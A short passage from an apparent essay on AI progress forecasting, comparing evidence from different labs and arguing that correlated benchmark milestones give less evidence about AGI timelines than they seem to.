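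Naam and the AI Futures Project's November update rely on evidence from different companies. Naam uses little data from Anthropic because the company hasn't published enough detail, while METR's estimate of faster progress comes from Anthropic, with much of the supporting data removed. Both findings could be right if progress is faster at Anthropic, or if faster progress on checkable tasks hasn't yet carried over to messy ones. In the second case, a forecaster could predict every benchmark correctly and still be wrong about AGI by many years.

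Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts as one of the field's main weaknesses. More milestones will help, but each adds less evidence than it seems to, because one advance often produces many of them. A forecaster who correctly guessed in 2020 that larger language models would keep improving could have been right about code, translation and exam questions. Those successes would all reflect one good judgement about one technology, and wouldn't show whether she was also right about how far it can go.
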